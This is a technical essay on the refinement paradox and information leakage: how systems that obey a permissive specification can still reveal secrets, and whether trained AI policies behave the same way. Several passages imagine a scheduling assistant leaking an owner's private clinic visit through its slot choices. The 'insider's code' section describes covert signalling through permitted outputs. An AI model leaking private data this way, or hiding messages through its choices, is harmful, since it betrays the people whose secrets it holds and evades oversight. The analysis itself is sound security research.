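# Trained policies as refinements of permissive specifications, and choices that depend on secrets

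## Specifications, refinement and how secrecy can be lost

A specification defines which behaviours a system may show. Engineers write it before they build the system, and they usually make it permissive, meaning it allows more than one output in the same situation. For example, the specification of a database query may fix which rows come back but not their order. Whoever builds the system decides what the specification leaves open. The resulting system is a refinement of the specification if the specification permits everything the system can do.

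In the late 1980s, computer security researchers found that refinement can destroy secrecy. A specification may hide a secret completely, yet a system that always follows it may still reveal the secret, because the builder is free to make the choice among permitted outputs depend on the secret. Researchers call this the refinement paradox. It matters for AI because developers of AI systems also start from permissive specifications. A written description of how an assistant should behave permits many replies, and training selects some of them. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns reward, and fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model on further data, both produce a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Whether the refinement paradox applies to such a policy depends on the exact statement of the result, which a very small example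 can show.

### A meeting at nine or ten

An assistant arranges its owner's appointments. A colleague asks for a meeting with her, the slots at 9:00 and 10:00 are both free, and the specification lets the assistant offer either. The owner's calendar also shows whether she has a clinic visit that week, which must stay private. Whether she has a visit is the secret, a value that a stated observer must not learn. The observer is the colleague, who sees the assistant's public outputs and may try to infer the secret from them.

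A trace is the full record of one run of a system, with its inputs, hidden values and outputs. In this case only the secret and the offer vary, so the specification permits four traces:

- no visit, 9:00
- no visit, 10:00
- visit, 9:00
- visit, 10:00

In the theory, the specification is this set. Suppose the colleague knows the set and receives an offer of 10:00. Two traces fit, one with a clinic visit and one without, so he can't rule out either. The same is true of an offer of 9:00.

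One developer builds an assistant that offers 9:00 in weeks without a visit and 10:00 in weeks with one. Its traces are (no visit, 9:00) and (visit, 10:00). Both are in the permitted set, so the assistant is a refinement and never violates the specification. But a colleague who is offered 10:00 can infer that there is a clinic visit that week. Another developer builds an assistant that always offers 9:00. Its traces, (no visit, 9:00) and (visit, 9:00), are also among the four permitted, so it is a refinement too, but the colleague learns nothing about the visit from its offer.

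If the assistant has to offer something in each kind of week, the specification has nine refinements, including itself. The table shows what the colleague can conclude with certainty from each refinement.

| Offers without a visit | With a visit: only 9:00 | With a visit: only 10:00 | With a visit: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 9:00 | nothing | always knows | 10:00 means a visit |
| Only 10:00 | always knows | nothing | 9:00 means a visit |
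| Either | 10:00 means no visit | 9:00 means no visit | nothing |

Six of the nine reveal something about the secret. Four of the nine are deterministic, with one fixed offer for each kind of week, and two of those four reveal the secret every time.

The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that the colleague knows which assistant he is dealing with. This is the field's usual setup, in which the observer knows every trace the system can produce and sees the public part of one of them. A colleague who knew only the permissive specification could not tell what his first 10:00 offer meant, though he would learn the rule after a few weeks in which he happened to hear about the clinic. The second assumption is that only the possibility of a trace matters, not its probability. An assistant that may offer either time in either kind of week could still offer 10:00 nine times in ten when there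 is a visit and one time in ten when there is none. All four traces would remain possible, but a 10:00 offer would still be evidence of a visit. A list of traces does not record such frequencies, and a policy consists of them, so policies also need a measure of leakage.

### How the result entered computer security

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. Since h is 0 or 1, the possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that possible outputs are independent of secrets. However, one of its refinements always outputs h, which violates the policy.

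Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* gives an even shorter example, in which a program's state consists of a visible variable v and a hidden variable h, both with values in a set T. The instruction "choose v from T" refines to "set v to h", since h is in T. An observer who sees the final v learns nothing about h from the original program, but learns h exactly from the refined one. A program can also reveal part of h. For example, setting v to the remainder of h on division by two reveals only whether h is odd. The meeting example has the same structure, but the danger is easier to overlook because the assistant's specification lists two times of day and never mentions the clinic, whereas Clarkson and Schneider's lists "output the secret" among the options.

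Morgan credits the paradox to a 1988 paper by Jeremy Jacob. Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, calls Jacob's paper of the following year the common reference and reports two difficulties from it. First, secrecy can fall or rise as a system loses traces. In the meeting example, removing (no visit, 10:00) from the full set means that an offer of 10:00 reveals a visit. If (visit, 10:00) is removed as well, the assistant always offers 9:00, which hides the visit again. Second, when there are several observers, a designer cannot secure the system against each of them separately, because securing it against one may undo the work done for another. Mantel concludes that engineers who refine a design in many steps would have to prove its secrecy again after each step, which takes so much work that they leave the question until the end, when all the design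 decisions have been made.

Even a small choice left open in a specification can leak a lot of information if an observer can use the system repeatedly. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, specify a machine with a single operation that may return either true or false. A malicious developer refines it so that it stores a private key as a number, returns true if the number is even and false if it is odd, and then halves the number. Each call reveals one bit of the key. In another of their examples, a login manager may return the list of user accounts in any order. The developer makes the order ascending if the administrator's password is below some guess and descending otherwise, and soon finds the password by changing the guess from call to call. A reader of either specification would be unlikely to suspect anything, since a choice such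 as the order of a list looks harmless.

All these refinements come from someone who means to leak, but the theory applies regardless of where the choice comes from. The thesis *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) compares building an implementation to choosing a scheduler, a rule that picks the next step wherever the specification leaves several open. It notes that the scheduler has to resolve all of these choices. A policy also resolves them, using probabilities.

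### Requirements on single traces and on whole sets

Why does refinement preserve some requirements and lose this one? The answer turns on what sort of thing a requirement is about.

A trace property is a requirement that one can check on each trace separately. Formally, it is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system with trace set T satisfies it if T ⊆ P. "The assistant offers only free slots" is a trace property. Another example, from Clarkson and Schneider, is that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Refinement preserves trace properties. If T satisfies P and T′ is a refinement of T, then T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P, so every trace of the refined system is still acceptable.

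Secrecy cannot be expressed as a set of acceptable traces, as the meeting example shows. Suppose some set P captured the requirement that the offer must not reveal the visit. The full specification meets this requirement, so P would have to contain all four of its traces. But then the assistant that offers 9:00 without a visit and 10:00 with one would also satisfy P, since both of its traces are among the four, even though its offer reveals whether there is a visit. So no such P exists. Whether the trace (visit, 10:00) reveals the visit depends on whether (no visit, 10:00) is also possible, which cannot be determined from the first trace alone.

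Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. Each set represents a system that the requirement allows, so a system whose full set of traces is T satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H. This definition remains standard and is used in *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025). *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys a decade of logical languages for stating such requirements. Hyperproperties can also express requirements other than secrecy. For example, a service contract may require the mean response time over all executions to stay below one second, which cannot be checked from any single execution. A refinement can break this requirement by dropping the fast executions and keeping the slow ones.

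### Two definitions of secrecy

Computer scientists have formalized "the output does not reveal the secret" as several hyperproperties. Two matter here because refinement affects them in opposite ways.

Generalized noninterference extends an older definition for deterministic systems, by Goguen and Meseguer, to systems with open choices. It requires that for any two traces of the system there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. Writing secret(t) and public(t) for those two parts of a trace t:

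∀ t₁, t₂ ∈ T  ∃ t₃ ∈ T :  secret(t₃) = secret(t₁)  and  public(t₃) = public(t₂)

*Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) gives the plain reading: whatever an attacker observes is possible under every secret input.

Observational determinism demands more. A system must look deterministic to the observer, so that any two runs which look alike to him at the start look alike throughout:

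∀ t, t′ ∈ T :  if t and t′ look alike at the start, then public(t) = public(t′)

Clarkson and Schneider formalise a slightly looser version. It ignores repeated states and lets one run stop earlier than the other, so a system could still leak by failing to finish. This difference does not arise for the assistant, which always replies.

The next question is whether these requirements are subset-closed. A requirement is subset-closed if, whenever a set of traces meets it, every subset does too.

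Generalized noninterference can hold for a set of traces but fail for a subset of it. It requires that, for any two traces in the set, the set also contains a trace with the secret of the first and the offer of the second. The four permitted traces meet this requirement because they include every combination of secret and offer. The subset containing only (no visit, 9:00) and (visit, 10:00) fails because it lacks (visit, 9:00), which combines the secret of the second trace with the offer of the first.

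Observational determinism is subset-closed, because any two traces in a subset were already in the larger set, where the condition held for them. Every run starts the same way for the colleague, with his request for a meeting, so the definition requires the same offer in all traces. The assistant that always offers 9:00 satisfies this, and removing one of its two traces cannot create a pair with different offers.

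Removing traces from a system can break generalized noninterference, because that definition requires certain traces to be present. It cannot break observational determinism, which is violated only when the system contains two traces that disagree.

Observational determinism is stable under refinement, but it is also restrictive. The permissive specification violates it by containing both 9:00 and 10:00, and of the nine refinements in the table only "always 9:00" and "always 10:00" satisfy it. Clarkson and Schneider mention good reasons to let a system's visible behaviour vary. Its scheduler may be unpredictable without being open to influence from secrets, or the designer may not know the probabilities involved and may write "either" instead. Generalized noninterference allows this variation, but refinement can then introduce a leak. *Whither Specifications as Programs* (Naumann and Ngo,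 2019) shows this for a requirement of the same for-all, there-exists kind, using a program with one secret bit and one public bit. The program leaves the secret bit unchanged and may set the public bit to anything, which gives eight traces and satisfies the requirement. Removing the four traces in which the final public bit differs from the secret leaves a program that copies the secret bit into the public one.

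### Which requirements survive every refinement

Clarkson and Schneider proved that refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties. The refinements of a set T are its subsets. If a hyperproperty H is subset-closed and T meets it, then by definition every refinement of T meets it too. If H is not subset-closed, some set T meets H but has a refinement T′ that does not.

Refinement "preserves" a property here only if every refinement keeps it. Some refinements keep generalized noninterference, such as the step from the full set to "always 9:00". Others can break it, so a developer can't rely on a proof for the specification alone.

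The result nearly restates the definition, so it is more useful to know which requirements are subset-closed. Every trace property is. So is every safety hyperproperty, Clarkson and Schneider's term for a requirement whose violation always shows up in finitely many finite runs and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. Observational determinism is a safety hyperproperty, since two runs are enough to show a violation. Generalized noninterference is not, because an observer who has seen only (no visit, 9:00) and (visit, 10:00) cannot rule out (visit, 9:00) occurring in a later run.

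For requirements written as formulas, there is a quicker way to check whether refinement preserves them. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) covers requirements that begin with a string of quantifiers over the system's traces, each "for all" or "there exists", followed by a condition on the chosen traces. If every quantifier is "for all", refinement preserves the requirement, because fewer traces leave fewer cases to satisfy. A "there exists" needs a witness, which refinement may have removed. When the formula says "for all traces there exists another", Lamport and Schneider can guarantee in general only that the requirement carries over to a system with the same traces as the original, meaning that refinement has removed none.

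The check is sufficient but not necessary. A requirement that passes it is safe, but one that fails needs further examination, because a formula may contain "there exists" and still express something subset-closed. The two authors give an example. When a system's commands are deterministic, Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference has two equivalent wordings, one using only "for all" and the other using "for all, there exists". The two wordings are no longer equivalent once commands may have several outcomes.

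The check also works on requirements written in ordinary prose. "Any two requests that look the same to the colleague get the same offer" is about all pairs of runs, so it will survive refinement. "The assistant offers only times that it might also have offered without the visit" may not survive, although it sounds like the same requirement. "Might also have" means that there exists a possible run in which the assistant offers that time without the visit, and the finished system may no longer allow that run. Lamport and Schneider point out in a footnote that requirements about probabilities fall outside the class of formulas.

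So far the specification and the system have recorded the same things, but a finished system often shows more than its specification describes. Even a "for all" requirement then protects only what the traces contain. In Lamport and Schneider's example, the specification describes characters on a screen, while the implementation deals with pixels. Jaeger and Hardin repair their login manager so that the list of accounts depends only on the accounts, then leak the password anyway by varying how long the operation takes. Similarly, an assistant that always offers 9:00 could reveal the clinic visit by answering more slowly in those weeks.

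This happens in real designs. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, study message passing between threads in an operating system. In their abstract specification, a message sent to a full queue is silently lost. An implementation that instead tells the sender the queue is full counts as a correct refinement under the usual method of proof, provided the proof compares only the contents of the queues. But the receiver can fill or empty its queue at will, so it can signal to a sender it is forbidden to pass information to. Two such hidden channels were already known in the single-core version of ARINC 653, a standard for partitioned operating systems, and Sun and colleagues found them in the multicore version too. The added detail causes the leak even if no open choice depends on a secret. For a trained assistant, the trace therefore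 has to include everything the colleague can perceive, including the wording and timing of a reply.

### Whether this is a paradox

Although Jaeger and Hardin present devious refinements themselves, they suggest that "paradox" may be an overstatement. They argue that refinement compares systems by their inputs and outputs, whereas confidentiality restricts how a result comes about. Refinement is also meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. On this view, it is unsurprising that facts about a specification fail to carry over to the systems built from it.

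The second argument is logically correct. In the set of four traces, the possible offers are the same with and without a visit, but the specification doesn't require this. It requires only an offer of 9:00 or 10:00, so the leaking assistant complies.

The first argument is weaker. Naumann and Ngo count this kind of secrecy among the requirements that concern observable behaviour, and the meeting example supports them. The assistant that leaks and the assistant that always says 9:00 make different offers, so someone who knew which weeks had clinic visits could tell them apart from the offers alone. Checking for secrecy requires comparing runs, and the set of traces contains everything needed to do that.

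Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, seems to put the matter better. An implementation refines a specification if it keeps every good property of a certain kind, and someone has to choose that kind beforehand. The subset definition amounts to choosing trace properties. A designer who cares about secrecy can begin to remedy its loss by choosing differently and working with a stricter notion of refinement.

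The objection makes the paradox less mysterious, but the following inference is still invalid: the specification keeps the secret, and the system refines the specification, so the system keeps the secret. It resembles a valid inference that engineers rely on daily, with "offers only free slots" in place of "keeps the secret". *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) still treats the failure for secrecy as an old and difficult problem, and extends a solution by Morgan from sequential programs to infrastructures with human actors.

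## What it means for a choice to depend on a secret

Because a policy consists of probabilities, whether a secret influences the choice is a separate question from whether an observer can learn the secret from the choice. For the assistant that offers 9:00 in ordinary weeks and 10:00 in clinic weeks, the answer to both questions is yes. For other systems, the answer to only one is yes, so the two properties need separate definitions.

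### Degrees of dependence

We write π(o | x, s) for the probability that a policy gives output o in situation x when the secret has value s. For the assistant, o is the time it offers, s is whether the owner has a clinic visit, and x is all the other information it has.

A choice depends on a secret most visibly when the secret changes the set of possible outputs, so that some output has positive probability under one value of the secret and zero probability under another. A list of traces is enough to detect this.

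A policy can also keep the same possible outputs and change only their probabilities, so that π(o | x, s) ≠ π(o | x, s′) for some output o. The assistant that is more likely to choose 10:00 in weeks with a visit does this. A choice is secret-dependent if its probabilities change when only the secret changes. A policy whose probabilities stay the same is secret-blind.

The subtlest kind of dependence appears only under intervention, which means changing the secret while holding everything else fixed, including the random draws. Suppose the assistant tosses a hidden fair coin. On heads it offers 9:00 in weeks without a visit and 10:00 in weeks with one, and on tails it does the reverse. It offers each time half the time in either kind of week, so the policy is secret-blind. Yet in any particular week, changing whether there is a visit while keeping the same coin toss would change the offer.

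If the possible outputs change with the secret, so do the output probabilities, and if the probabilities change, intervening on the secret would change the output for at least some random draws. The coin example shows that an intervention can change the output for some draws without changing the probabilities. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference is stated as an intervention. Lowe (2004), in *Semantic models for information flow*, describes it in terms of what an observer would have seen if the users with access to secrets had done nothing. Goguen and Meseguer considered deterministic machines, which make no random draws, so all three kinds of dependence coincide in those machines.

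### Leakage in bits

Leakage measures what the observer gains. It starts from entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If a secret S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a value that the observer already knows has none. The conditional entropy H(S | O) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the observer has seen the output O. Leakage is the difference, which information theorists call mutual information:

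I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

Suppose the owner has a clinic visit in half of all weeks and the colleague knows this. Before he receives an offer, his uncertainty about whether there is a visit that week is one bit. Suppose also that an assistant offers 10:00 in 55% of weeks with a visit and 45% of weeks without one. An offer of 10:00 then raises the probability of a visit from 50% to 55%, and an offer of 9:00 lowers it to 45%. Either way, 0.993 bits of uncertainty remain, so the leakage is 0.007 bits.

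| Policy | Offers 10:00 without a visit | Offers 10:00 with a visit | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | never | never | 0 |
| Slightly biased | 45% of the time | 55% of the time | 0.007 |
| Strongly biased | 10% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.53 |
| Fully dependent | never | always | 1 |

These figures depend on how common visits are. If the owner had a visit only every tenth week, the fully dependent policy would leak 0.47 bits, because the colleague would have less to learn. In *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, McIver and Morgan remove this dependence by taking the largest leakage over all initial distributions of the secret. They also take the largest leakage over every way of settling the program's free choices. By this measure, a program that publishes whether a hidden number is odd or even leaks one bit.

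Average leakage can be low even if a policy occasionally reveals the secret completely. For example, an assistant might offer 9:00 every week, except that in one visit week out of a hundred it offers 10:00. Its leakage is about 0.005 bits, less than that of the slightly biased policy, but anyone who receives a 10:00 offer knows that there is a visit. *Quantifying Opacity* (Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas, 2013) therefore uses separate measures for the probability that a run reveals the secret completely and for how reliable an observer's guesses are otherwise.

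In a deterministic machine, outputs depend on a secret exactly when they leak information about it. Bérard and colleagues cite a theorem by Millen that such a machine satisfies noninterference exactly when the mutual information between secret inputs and outputs is zero. With randomness, or with other information that correlates with the secret, dependence and leakage can occur without each other.

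### Choices that depend on a hidden key

The assistant with the hidden coin leaks nothing to a colleague who can't see the coin. The coin works as a key, so someone who can see it learns from every offer whether there is a visit, and the leakage is a full bit.

David Chaum's well-known dining cryptographers protocol relies on this effect. Three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner, and they want to know whether it was one of them without finding out which. Each pair tosses a coin that the third cannot see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins she saw were the same or different, but one who paid says the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid. Four patterns of announcements have an odd number, and Garcia, van Rossum and Sokolova (2007), in *Probabilistic Anonymity and Admissible Schedulers*, restate Chaum's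 theorem that each occurs with probability 1/4 whichever cryptographer paid. So what each cryptographer says depends on whether she paid, but the announcements do not reveal which of the three did.

Text watermarking is a commercial use of keyed choices. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution. SynthID-Text draws many candidates from this distribution, uses a secret key and the few preceding tokens to compute a pseudo-random score for each, and picks one through a knockout tournament in which higher scores win. Someone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether they are higher than expected by chance. In the version designed to preserve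 quality, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys, so a single choice looks like ordinary sampling to a reader without the key.

Google tested the watermark on live users of its Gemini assistant by comparing ratings of nearly 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that users did not find the marked text worse, but weaker evidence that nobody could detect the mark, because users were not looking for it. Someone who collected many continuations of the same few words under one key could notice that some tokens came up too often. Google released the code in October 2024 and in May 2025 announced a portal for detecting its watermarks in text, images, audio and video.

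An auditor who only counts outputs can therefore miss a dependence completely. To find it, she must either have the key or vary the hidden value while holding everything else fixed.

### Reading the secret in order to hide it

Sometimes a system has to consult a secret to avoid revealing it. In an example from *Formal approaches to information hiding*, a secret with the value a or b goes to one of three components. The first always outputs a, the second always outputs b, and the third outputs the secret.

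Suppose the third component receives the secret in a third of all runs. If the other two share the remaining runs equally, the output matches the secret two times in three, which leaks 0.08 bits. The outputs a and b become equally likely under either secret if the first component gets a quarter of the remaining runs when the secret is a and three quarters when it is b. Whoever assigns the runs must know the secret to do this, so the assignment is a secret-dependent choice, but it reduces the leakage of the whole system to zero. A rule that the secret must never influence any internal choice would forbid this assignment.

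### Following a proxy

Denying a policy access to the secret is not enough either, because the policy may depend on something correlated with the secret. Suppose the assistant cannot see the clinic entry but can see the owner's taxi bookings, and offers 10:00 whenever she has booked a taxi. If she books a taxi in nine out of ten weeks with a visit and in one out of ten weeks without, her colleague learns 0.53 bits, exactly as much as from the strongly biased policy in the table.

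What the intervention holds fixed determines whether this assistant depends on the secret. If the intervention changes the clinic entry but not the taxi booking, the offer stays the same. But if the owner had never planned the visit, they would probably not have booked the taxi, and the offer would have been different. A requirement that the secret must not influence a choice therefore has to state whether influence through consequences of the secret, such as the taxi booking, counts. If the requirement is instead that the colleague must not learn the secret, it applies to the taxi booking either way.

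In a program, elapsed time can be a proxy for a secret. *Secure Typed Languages* (Meyers, 2019) gives an example with two threads running in parallel. The first sets a variable to true, pauses for 100 units of time if a secret bit is 1, and then sets the variable to false. The second waits 50 units and copies the variable into a public output. If the secret is 1, the second thread copies the variable before it changes back to false, and otherwise it copies it afterward. The output therefore reveals the secret, even though the second thread never reads it.

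McIver and Morgan show how hard it is to define a choice that cannot depend on a hidden variable h. Suppose a program sets a visible bit l to 0 or 1 without using h. It should make no difference if the program first copies h into l and then overwrites l with 0. Removing the overwriting should make no difference either, since the program is about to choose l anyway. But then the program copies h into l and makes a choice that may depend on l, though not on h. It may leave l unchanged, which reveals h, even though each step follows from ordinary rules of programming. McIver and Morgan avoid this leak by giving up the rule that overwriting a revealed value is the same as never having revealed it.

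### When the task requires dependence

If the clinic visit takes up the 9:00 slot, an assistant that offers only free slots has to offer 10:00, so a ban on all dependence on the secret would conflict with the task. A more reasonable requirement is that the colleague learn nothing about the visit except that 9:00 is taken. This means that the leakage is zero for someone who already knows 9:00 is taken.

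Elections need the same kind of requirement, because the result has to depend on the votes. A unanimous result reveals how everyone voted. Garcia and colleagues therefore require only that watching the voting protocol reveals nothing beyond what the result reveals. Password checks also have to release a little information. An attacker who tries one four-digit code, when all codes are equally likely, learns about 0.0015 bits on average. Meyers points out that attackers can abuse a permitted release. If an attacker can overwrite the stored password with some other secret, they can use the password check to test guesses about that secret.

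### Small biases over many runs

The slightly biased assistant reveals almost nothing in one week, but it reveals more over repeated offers if the secret stays the same. Suppose the secret is whether the owner has a chronic illness, and the assistant offers 10:00 with probability 55% if she does and 45% if she does not. A colleague who guesses from the more frequent offer is right 55% of the time after one offer, about 84% after 101 offers and about 99% after 501. Each offer leaks at most about 0.007 bits, so he would need at least 138 offers to learn the whole bit.

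Meyers uses a program that outputs either a secret number or a random one. No single output proves what the secret is, because the random branch could have produced it, so the program passes a test that checks only which outputs are possible. Over many runs, though, the secret number appears more often than any other. If the numbers go from 1 to 100 and each branch is equally likely, the secret appears in about half the runs and every other number in about one run in 200.

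### Schedulers that see secrets

So far the assistant has made its own choices. In concurrent systems, where several components run at once, a scheduler chooses which component acts next. A scheduler that can see private information can reveal it even if every component follows its instructions.

*Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007) describes a receiver that tosses a private coin to decide which of two senders to accept a message from. It then emits the same signal, "ok", in either case. Two attackers are waiting for the signal, but only one can receive it, and that one publicly announces that it has. A scheduler that has access to the coin's result can pass the signal to the first attacker if the first sender succeeded and to the second attacker otherwise, so the announcement identifies the sender. The dining cryptographers protocol has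 a similar weakness. It does not fix the order in which the cryptographers speak, so a scheduler whose choices can depend on who paid can make the payer speak last.

Against a scheduler that sees everything, even protocols that experts regard as anonymous fail. Researchers have therefore restricted what the scheduler may use:

- Garcia and colleagues require it to make equivalent choices whenever the visible history is the same and the system could continue in equivalent ways.
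- Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi attach labels to the steps of a program and let the scheduler choose only by label, so a designer can hide a private choice by giving its branches the same labels.
- Van der Meyden and Zhang (2013), in *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers*, require that its decisions do not depend on which actions the secret user performs.

These are all versions of secret-blindness that apply to whoever settles the free choices. They are also requirements on real systems because, as Garcia and colleagues note, anyone who implements a protocol must also implement a scheduler.

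### Free choice as an enemy or a helper

When a specification says "either 9:00 or 10:00", a cautious reader assumes that the choice may be made in the worst possible way. *Formal approaches to information hiding* calls this the demonic reading. This reading is usual in concurrency theory, where a specification is correct only if every permitted alternative is acceptable. The angelic reading instead assumes that the alternatives will remain available and hide the secret. Under generalized noninterference, which relies on the angelic reading, an offer of 10:00 is harmless because the assistant might have made the same offer without a visit.

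The angelic reading makes insecure systems look secure because it relies on possibilities that an implementation need not keep. In an extreme case from Lowe, a specification allows either a process that copies every secret input to the observer or a process that may do anything at all. This specification permits exactly the same behaviour as the second process alone, since "anything at all" already includes copying secrets. Several published definitions accept it as secure. The computer scientist Bill Roscoe and his co-authors, quoted by McIver and Morgan, wrote that defending such a verdict would take "a high order of sophistry". The three-component system has the same defect in a subtler form. Definitions that compare possible behaviour accept it because a and b are possible outputs under either secret, but the match between the two cases assumes a scheduler that reads the secret and chooses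 so as to hide it.

Anyone who wants free choice to hide a secret has to guarantee that the choice remains. Huang and Roscoe (2006), in *Extending noninterference properties to the timed world*, accept that this means abandoning refinement, since a developer may no longer remove alternatives. Van der Meyden and Zhang reach a related result for schedulers. Of their definitions based on what an observer can deduce, only those that hold even if the observer learns the schedule continue to hold when a developer narrows the scheduler's options.

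The demonic reading also leads to definitions that reject many secure systems, as Huang and Roscoe concede. Roscoe's definition requires the observer's view to be deterministic. Lowe objects that it rejects a system in which the observer sees a free choice but the secret user cannot act at all. Huang and Roscoe write that visible free choice is safe only if the secret user has no influence on it.

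A specification can meet this condition by replacing a free choice with a random one. McIver and Morgan point out that a fair coin toss, unlike a free choice, has no refinement except itself. They also distinguish "always 0, or always 1" from "always either 0 or 1", which standard models of programs treat as identical. With the first, the developer decides once, without reference to the secret, and either resulting program is safe. With the second, the program may decide again each time, and its choice may depend on the secret.

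### An insider's code

Roscoe distinguishes two threats. The observer may be a spy trying to find out what an unsuspecting user is doing, or the user may be a mole who wants to pass information to the observer using a code they agreed on in advance. The mole can do this using only permitted actions. For example, if an assistant may offer any of eight free slots and has agreed with the colleague what each slot stands for, each offer can carry three bits about anything the assistant knows. In general, the maximum number of bits per output is the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted outputs.

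A mole can also defeat a system that protects secrets with random keys. Lowe retells an example by Wittbold and Johnson, in which a machine holds a hidden random bit k. The secret user can ask to see k, and the observer then receives an unrelated random bit. She can also enter a bit of her own. The observer then receives that bit if k is 0 and its opposite if k is 1, and the machine picks a new k. Whatever she enters, the observer could receive any sequence of bits, so the machine passes a test of whether he can deduce her inputs. But she can send him a 1 by first asking for k, then entering 1 if k is 0 and 0 if k is 1. She can repeat this as often as she likes, sending one bit with every two actions.

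The test failed because it considered the secret user's inputs but ignored the outputs she had seen from the machine. Wittbold and Johnson replaced it with one that covers strategies, which are rules for choosing each input based on earlier outputs. Roscoe and Huang (2013), in *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP*, observe that guarding against a mole may be much harder in practice than guarding against a spy. But if the designer does not know what the secret user will do, the proof is the same in both cases, because it has to cover everything she might do.

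## Whether a trained policy is a refinement of its specification

A mole has to agree on a code with the observer in advance, and a malicious developer has to write one into the program. Training needs neither. It adjusts a policy until its outputs score well, and in doing so it settles the choices that the specification left open. The case for carrying the refinement paradox over to such a policy has four premises:

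1. The specification permits several behaviours in the same situation.
2. Training returns one policy, which is narrower than the permitted set.
3. The policy receives the secret, or something correlated with it.
4. Nothing in the specification requires the choice to ignore the secret.

The policy may therefore reveal the secret, or act on it, without breaking any rule about single outputs. "May" means only that nothing rules this out. How likely it is depends on what training rewards, and only experiments can show whether it happens.

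### Specifications that leave choices open

In reinforcement learning, permissive specifications have a formal counterpart called a shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions an agent might try while learning by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields for agents that cannot observe the full state of their surroundings. The shield tracks the set B of states the agent might be in, given everything it has observed, and allows a set of actions ν(B). Carr and colleagues call ν a permissive policy because it defines the set of all policies that choose only allowed actions. If the specification is to avoid certain bad states, every policy in the set avoids them with certainty. The shield does not rank these policies, so the learning algorithm chooses among them.

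For language models, the specification is a written document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults such as tone, which they can. Most hard rules are prohibitions, which don't specify what the model does instead.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how differently models use this latitude. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that force an answer to favour one value in a pair over the other. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring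 it). At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of about 300,000 requests, and most of the models differed significantly on more than 70,000.

Disagreement alone does not prove that a specification permits different answers, since some of the answers may break a rule and the four companies do not share a specification. A further test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer, because it covers five OpenAI models that share one published specification. Three language models, including one of the five, voted on whether each answer complied. Of 1,000 scenarios on which the five models disagreed strongly, 17.9% had all five answers judged compliant. In one of these, a user asks how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refuse to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggest other ways to stay safe and others only refuse. Zhang and colleagues treat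 this as a defect in the specification, which they consider too coarse to separate the better answers from the worse. The result is also direct evidence that models trained towards the same document settle its open choices differently.

A written specification separates permitted from forbidden answers less precisely than a set of traces does. Any two of the three judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers. For example, they disagreed about a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One judge found no false statement in it, and another considered the omission itself inaccurate. In such cases training fixes an interpretation of the rule as well as a choice among the answers it permits.

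### Which policy training returns

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied a task with many equally correct policies. The task, ParityMNIST, is a variant of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A label is correct if it has the same parity (even or odd) as the digit, so a picture of a 4 can be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They first trained a small network on 500 of these images, each with a label drawn at random from the five correct ones, and on 500 pictures of clothing. Then they trained it further on the parity task alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

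Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, so those answers determine the policy. One version of this training labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on correct parity. Any division of probability among the five correct labels would have earned the maximum reward, but the network ended up close to where it had started.

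The measure of closeness is KL divergence, which for a distribution q and a starting distribution p is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log₂ (q(y) / p(y))

Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each even label a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. The nearest fully correct policy drops the odd labels and raises each even one to 20%, which is 0.15 bits away. Always answering 0 is just as correct but is 2.47 bits away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods, converge to the nearest fully rewarded policy. The proof assumes that each answer earns either full reward or none, and it requires a condition on the set of available policies that neural networks do not generally meet. In the experiment, reinforcement learning came close to the nearest correct policy without reaching it. The network forgot even less when the researchers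 calculated that policy for each image and used it to generate labels for supervised fine-tuning.

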